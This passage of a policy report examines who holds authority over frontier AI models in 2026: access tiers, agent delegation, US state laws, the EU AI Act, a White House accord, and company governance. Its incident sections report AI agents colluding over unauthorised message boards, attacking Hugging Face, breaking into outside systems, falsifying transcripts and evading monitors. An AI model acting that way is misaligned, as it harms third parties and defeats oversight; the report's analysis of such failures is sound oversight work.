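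A model that fits on a home computer is further behind the frontier. Stanger describes new laptop chips that can run a model with 120 billion weights and calls such a model "approaching frontier capability". One model of that size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 the following April. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is well over a year of progress. Newer small models will have narrowed it, but people who want full control of their own copy still have to use a less capable model.

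### One model, two sets of users

The developer of a closed model decides who gets which abilities. The clearest example is the model that Anthropic offers as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that both versions cost $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. A hospital laboratory that uses Mythos therefore pays nothing extra for the abilities that Fable's safeguards block, but it needs Anthropic's approval, which other customers lack.

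Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes to that approval, one for life scientists and one for security teams. The security route also unlocks advanced cybersecurity abilities on cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and on future ones. Access therefore depends on the customer as well as the model, and a security team that is approved once can use abilities that other customers of the same models cannot. Access was even narrower in April 2026, when Anthropic offered the first Mythos model by invitation to about 50 partners.

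Stanger accepts graded access in principle, and thinks users should have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous abilities, much as drivers need a licence. Stanger objects that a private firm made such a weighty decision alone, without public deliberation. The complaint is fair, though drawing up the invitation list in public would have been slow, and AISI ranks that month's jump in cyber ability among the largest it has observed. The licence comparison suggests what could be improved without losing speed. Drivers know the test in advance and can appeal to a public authority if they fail, whereas a laboratory that Anthropic turns down has only the recourse Anthropic chooses to give it.

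Developers also grade access by location, sometimes releasing models later in the European Union and the United Kingdom than elsewhere, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to find out how often this happened and how often regulation was the cause. The cause matters for residual authority. If rules cause the delays, a government that sets conditions gets access later as a result, but if the companies have commercial reasons, it would have waited anyway.

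The developer's own staff have better access than any of these customers. Before Fable 5.2 went on sale, Anthropic's engineers had used it for software migrations that they considered otherwise infeasible, and the model had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. Outsiders cannot measure the gap between unreleased and released models, because developers choose when to disclose that an unreleased model exists. In one case, that of the first Mythos model, the wait for a public version was under three months. That is shorter than the open-weight lag, but anyone who wants an open copy must wait through both.

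### What people hand over

The most detailed figures on delegation come from a developer's data on its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often its researchers' coding agents finish a job without help, with jobs sorted by how long a person would need. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

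These are estimates by the company that makes the agents, based on jobs its staff chose to give them. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what they are good at and hand over more of it, or it could understate the improvement if researchers grow more ambitious and hand over harder jobs. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, which suggests that at least part of the rise reflects real improvement.

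The September report also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Fortune (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. By these accounts, researchers keep formal authority and much of the real authority. But they rely on reports of results to judge which ones to pursue, and agents increasingly run the experiments.

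Fortune found that a few people at the company direct many agents at once, while most use them sparingly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. Several teams have stopped holding the office hours where colleagues helped one another with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. The change is small and may be entirely sensible, but it is how the power to replace erodes, since the colleagues who used to answer such questions get less practice.

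Figures on AI use outside the laboratories are larger but less informative, because they don't measure how much each adopter relies on AI. Stark Insider (2026), summarising the Stanford report, reports that 88% of organisations had adopted AI in 2025 and that 53% of the population had done so within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet spread. Four in five university students use generative AI for coursework, and Epoch puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. A company would count as an adopter if one team wrote advertisements with a chatbot, and so would a ministry where a model drafts rulings.

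Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno collect studies of people who consult AI about their health, legal trouble, money or emotional problems. Younger people seem more willing to do so. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out, older research on automation gives no reason to assume that people who consult a machine will obey it. Some people rely on machines too much, some too little, and some abandon them after seeing a single error. In some experiments, however, people followed advice more closely when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Words typical of language models have also become more common in academic writing and even in podcasts. This is an indirect sign that the models influence how people write and speak, but it doesn't show that people are handing decisions over to them.

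Developers hold millions of records of actual conversations, which would help researchers study delegation but have two limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. The company decides which conversations to analyse, how to classify them and whether to publish the results. A log also ends when the user closes the window, so it can show that someone asked whether to leave a job, but not whether that person resigned or asked a friend first. To study delegation, researchers would have to track what people do after the conversation.

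Dependence goes beyond use and is measured by how hard it would be to leave. A benefits agency that uses a model for a single task depends on it if the agency has let its experienced referees go, while someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day but could stop tomorrow does not. One obstacle Stanger singles out for individuals is that the months of conversations and corrections that make a system useful to them can't move with them to a competitor. Stanger's conclusion that users have "no exit and no voice" goes too far on exit, given how many developers compete and how quickly open-weight models follow. But leaving does get harder the longer someone stays, and adoption rates don't measure that.

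### Whom people hold responsible, and who gets asked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to democratic norms.

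The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and 16.6% to competition between developers or states, which may push them to release unsafe systems. The centralisation of power was among the five most severe risks. It was also one of five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that people would take practical countermeasures.

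Those percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies. The scale also puts $100 billion in losses, which a bad hurricane can cause, on the same level as a million deaths, so an expert thinking of money would give a higher probability than one thinking of lives. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

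The panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because those best placed to reduce the risks are not those who would suffer most from them. They define responsibility as a combination of being able to address a risk, being obliged to address it, and being the one whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A developer can score highly on the first and third because it holds the model's weights. The panel's ratings therefore support calling on developers to act, but not letting them decide alone what counts as safe enough.

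Public opinion is harder to measure, partly because few people have considered the questions before. In 2024, when fraudsters were flooding social media with deepfake investment advertisements, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 citizens, matched to the population, to deliberate online about what platforms should do. Many initially favoured legally requiring platforms to make their algorithms transparent, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they had weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed a requirement to detect and label AI-generated content.

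An opinion poll on the first morning would thus have led lawmakers to favour a measure that many of the same people abandoned after discussing it. Any poll about AI calls for similar caution, however large the sample. A poll also falls short of consent, because consent requires an opportunity to refuse, and respondents who disapprove of a model's rules still have to live with them. The Taiwanese citizens were debating rules for platforms, so their conclusions don't carry over to how a model should behave, but the same procedure could be used for that question. A panel could decide, for example, how much doubt a drafting tool should resolve in a claimant's favour.

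Larger exercises involve more people but in less depth. Warren County in Kentucky, with almost 150,000 inhabitants, spent a month asking residents online what the place should become over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about one in twenty, responded, proposing 4,000 ideas and voting on them. Because participants chose themselves, their votes can't represent the county as those of a randomly selected group might, but the organisers heard proposals that no questionnaire would have contained.

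How the public's answers are used depends on who asked for them. Taiwan's government wrote the citizens' concerns into its anti-fraud legislation within months. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on what users may post, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board.

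## Authority kept on paper in laws, contracts and company rules

Facebook's Oversight Board held only the powers that Facebook gave it. Frontier developers in the United States are subject to state laws as well as rules they set themselves, and those that sell in Europe also answer to the European Commission. State and European rules, a White House accord, company charters and customer contracts determine on paper who may know about a model, inspect it, set conditions for it, stop it or replace it.

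### Whom the state laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict frontier AI bill, in 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor completed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by signing an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

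The three laws share their main thresholds. They cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

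A fixed computation threshold is easier to write into law than "close to the best", but it becomes outdated. These laws would not cover a company that reached the frontier with less computation, and would still cover one that had fallen far behind. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition each year, which only the legislature can adopt. The department must take into account whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets the definition.

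| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

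All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A drafting tool that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people would not break any of these laws.

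### The power to know

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses to what extent outside evaluators took part. The report is due before or when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so a customer may learn of a major change only on the day it happens.

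Models that a company uses only in-house don't trigger this report, because California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify a different schedule, while *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the final RAISE text, requires the state's new AI office to agree to one. Officials can learn something about unreleased models that the public can't, but they depend on the company's own assessment.

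California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but they define the term narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's deception of its developer counts if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition would often exclude an agent that broke into a stranger's database and copied it without hurting anyone. This gap matters because developers disclosed several break-ins by their models in 2026.

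Employees are another source of information. California forbids developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

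### The power to inspect

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and what they learn informs later laws.

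SB 53 covers what companies must disclose in more detail than how officials can check it. California's attorney general can sue a company for making a materially false statement or failing to follow its own framework, but the Act itself gives no official a right to test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the Act doesn't establish who may read it, so officials might need to sue to obtain it.

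Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and acknowledge that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Finding independent experts may be difficult, since people with the right skills move between the parties. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

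Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law's audit requirement as a move beyond self-reported compliance to independent verification. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, examine the company's internal controls and explain every departure from the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

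Much of the Act requires a developer to write a framework and follow it, so a developer with undemanding rules could pass the audit by obeying them. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which is why the Act's screening for conflicts of interest matters. Among other states, California will set standards for auditors and bar unregistered ones, while Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation.

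The European Union has the most direct right of inspection. Its AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's power over unreleased models is less certain.

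### The power to set conditions

In the three American states, developers write most of the conditions they must meet. A developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but the developer sets the thresholds and decides which safeguards are sufficient. A developer that breaks its published framework can be fined.

The company can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows a developer to relax a rule, release a model under the new rule and explain the change a few weeks later. Rivals, journalists and regulators would notice, but neither California's Act nor New York's gives anyone a right to refuse the change.

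The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which lists its main owners and contacts, and paying its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act sets no safety test for accepting the statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The office's power to write further reporting rules may prove more important.

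In Washington, the administration has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump wants officials to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- **Controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
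- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator:** an independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee:** independent directors oversee the other three layers and receive their reports.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last commitment is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem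 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) includes a description of it as "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding". The task force has nevertheless warned companies that it won't tolerate late notification of incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is building a system for developers to alert the government to breaches and hacks, and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

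The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, whether or not anyone gets hurt, which is more than the state laws require. The accord doesn't oblige companies to copy this promise into their published frameworks, but doing so could make it enforceable, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

Congress had enacted no comparable law by early December 2026. The accord's signatories accept that turning their measures into law may eventually make sense. The states have prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. Illinois has a similar rule, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

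A federal law could also override the state rules, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of an agreement between a developer and a federal body.

### The last word inside the company

Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which generally gives more weight to Anthropic's instructions than to business customers', and more to business customers' than to users'. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic says this is because it is legally responsible for the model, and not because it has any special wisdom. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's basic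 rules above a business customer's instructions, and those above a user's.

Both companies publish these documents, so outsiders can compare a model's behavior with its specification. Neither document gives customers or regulators a veto over the next version.

Contracts may protect customers better. An agency could require a fixed version of a model, notice of any change, access to test results and help with moving to another supplier. Large buyers can negotiate such terms, but small buyers mostly accept the supplier's standard terms. Anthropic, for example, has promised API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. An agency that needs six months to return to manual appeals could still be four months short. The state laws don't help the agency, since only the attorney general can sue for the fines under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois Acts give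 private parties no right to sue.

### The powers to stop and replace

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California's legislature left this requirement out of SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that critics had called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The second objection is more persuasive for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, than for closed ones. The law firm ZwillGen lists other duties in SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks, including yearly outside audits and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. New York has since adopted that time limit, and Illinois has adopted both.

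None of the three state laws contains a power to halt a model because it is dangerous. A state could still try to use its other laws, which these three leave intact. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, and can fine it for refusing. An order wouldn't apply to copies outside the EU, though a company would find it hard to hide a recall from its American customers.

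Some bodies inside the companies can also stop a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments from OpenAI before letting it restructure in October 2025. Under these commitments, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. In decisions on safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general have this leverage because a charity controls the business, which is not the case at Google or Meta.

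Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, however, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Both structures work through directors, who know mainly what managers and auditors tell them. The accord's fourth layer would help if its committees heard from the auditors directly.

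Replacing a developer's model is largely up to its customers. SB 53 plans a step towards a public alternative, a state cloud called CalCompute with its own staff, ideally within the University of California. But this part of the Act takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Even then, it requires a 14-member group to design the system, report by January 2027 and then dissolve. CalCompute would offer computing power to researchers, so a benefits agency that had lost its supplier would still need a model.

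### Company discretion or binding rules

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the voluntary approach by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There are good arguments for this view. Developers understand their systems best, and fixed rules may soon be out of date. Voluntary commitments can also take effect sooner. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois's audits begin almost 18 months after its governor signed the law.

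When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he argued that without binding rules a handful of actors could evade accountability and leave ordinary people to bear the consequences, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He also blamed Washington's inaction on politicians "captive to special interests". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed the voluntary safety accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that money shaped the accord, but it is a reason not to let the signatories alone judge whether they have kept it.

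Some developers support binding rules. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start", and both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A careful company may gain from a law that holds careless rivals to the same standard. Support from the regulated companies can also mean that a law requires little of them, and SB 315 lets them set the thresholds.

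Confidentiality is a weaker argument for giving developers discretion than it first appears. California's legislature found that incident reports could threaten public safety if the state published them. That is a reason to keep some documents from the public, but not from inspectors. The confidential summaries on internal use already show how a state can receive sensitive information without publishing it. Expertise is a better argument, and it supports letting developers draft safeguards. It doesn't give them any special claim to decide whether they have complied, or how much risk other people should bear.

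### Who holds which power

| Holder | Know | Inspect | Set conditions | Stop | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Frameworks, release reports, incidents, summaries on internal use | No right in either Act to test a model | Can enforce the developer's own framework | No power to halt a dangerous model | California may fund public computing |
| Illinois | Much the same, with frameworks from 2028 | Through an auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | Can enforce the framework and the audit duty | No power to halt a dangerous model | None |
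| European Commission | Can demand documents | Can evaluate a model or appoint experts | Can require compliance and safeguards | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None |
| White House, under the accord | What signatories agree to report | Signatories hire their own auditors | By agreement, without penalties | None | None |
| OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust | Mainly through directors | Mainly through directors | Through the boards they appoint | OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | Can change directors |
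| Customers | Public reports and any notice in the contract | Only by contract | Within the developer's limits | Can stop using the service | Can switch, if they have kept an alternative |
| The developer | Its own tests, logs and staff reports | Full access | Writes the framework and the model's rules | Can withdraw a closed model | Can substitute another model |

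## How that authority worked in the incidents and disputes of 2026

Between February and December 2026, developers, officials and courts used or fought over most of these powers. In six cases, the public record is detailed enough to establish, at least roughly, who first learned of a problem, who could have acted and who did.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The two companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to other methods rather than to correct a programming error.

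The developers knew first and say they told the US government promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't judge how prompt they were. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the private talks go back to the summer, and a third company, Google, also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the three has broken the encryption, according to the article, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

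The public heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, called for an immediate move to "post-quantum" cryptography in national security systems. Cryptographers designed these newer methods to withstand quantum computers, and the flaws don't affect the official US standards for them. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that on the same day eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the two developers, urged everyone else to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, also one of the eight, confirmed that it had been briefed, called the subject "a big deal" and wrote that Cloudflare could not yet give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that the two methods behind most online banking and card payments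 could be at risk. Three days later the developers announced that there was no immediate threat to the public. Both messages may be accurate, but a bank's head of security could not check either.

The NSA may also have tried to stop the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt this work and to limit any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their joint statement, the developers defend their testing as good practice and do not mention a pause.

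Neither the state laws nor the White House accord gives the NSA a right to order such a pause, so the companies could have refused if it asked. VandeHei reports, however, that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is accurate, the federal government has real authority over unreleased models without a published formal right, which is the reverse of the referee's problem. This power is hard to judge because nobody outside knows which models the administration held back or why. The agency's two jobs could also conflict, since a code-breaker may have its own reasons for wanting few people to work on a flaw.

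The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They made these choices in close consultation with the government, and the joint statement doesn't show who would have had the final say if they had disagreed. The NSA seems to have decided at least the timing of its warning on its own, because VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected.

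Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Some intelligence officials draw the opposite lesson from foreign competition, fearing that China could steal the American work. A pause would only delay a rival who relies on theft and can't make the discovery independently. Time matters because even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the flaws than almost anyone, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Goldwasser's argument is therefore convincing against a long halt to research, but less convincing against temporary secrecy about the results. Organisations can begin switching without knowing the details, though they will struggle to decide which systems to move first.

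### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

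The main attack began on 11 July and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. OpenAI researchers later told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, though it isn't clear when the staff noticed. OpenAI also slowed its most advanced training while it improved security, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*. So the company decided what to investigate, what to publish and what to stop. The newsletter Platformer points out that no rule required it to publish so much detail.

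OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could examine. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and read or searched about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions. It excluded from the review earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. It could also redact anything non-public apart from the terms of the engagement. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's text notes otherwise.

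Access improved over time. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. But METR could only request access, and it acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

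Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of them overlooked a large amount of data, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the reviewing agents had lied. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the principal's effort to become informed depended partly on another copy of the agent.

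### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

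In each case, the model had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In one of the incidents, a model published harmful code, which an outside service's automatic defences removed about an hour later, before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but later revised that judgement.

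The search covered 141,006 test runs but was incomplete. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Preparing for an outside review thus led the company to correct its account before the review had begun.

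Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those in a second stage and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. People could not have done this review, because at ten minutes a transcript it would have taken about 770 person-years of work.

Finding all four again is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them when it set up the wider search. Hiding disguised incidents among the transcripts, as a benefits agency might plant faulty drafts, would give a better idea of how many Claude misses. Some new AI monitors that Anthropic tested on the three original incidents would have missed the most worrying one, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. A reviewer that shares the outlook of the model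 it reviews could repeat that mistake throughout its 9.2 million reviews.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks and may be extended. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. But METR has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

### A public tester and a regulator

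On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, and the model took actions online that AISI hadn't authorised. The model did not escape its test environment, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

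In this case, a public body knew first and could publish what it had seen. It could inspect the model because it had access to it and staff able to test it. But that access is easily lost. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its pre-release models, but halted its own only briefly. It has since set security requirements that partners must meet before running such models without safeguards. The pause was reasonable, since a partner's environment had caused four of the incidents, but it also gave outsiders fewer chances to catch the next problem before release.

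The European Commission has stronger formal powers but acted later. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exclusion for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission, which has the broadest right of any regulator to inspect models, cannot use that right at the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

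The incidents also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deployers can keep a system within limits. OpenAI's agents got past barriers the company thought were secure, which counts against the argument. Anthropic's models used a connection people had left open, which is evidence of poor precautions more than of a model too clever to contain. All of these systems were working on hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, so the argument may still hold for a tool that drafts appeals.

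### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

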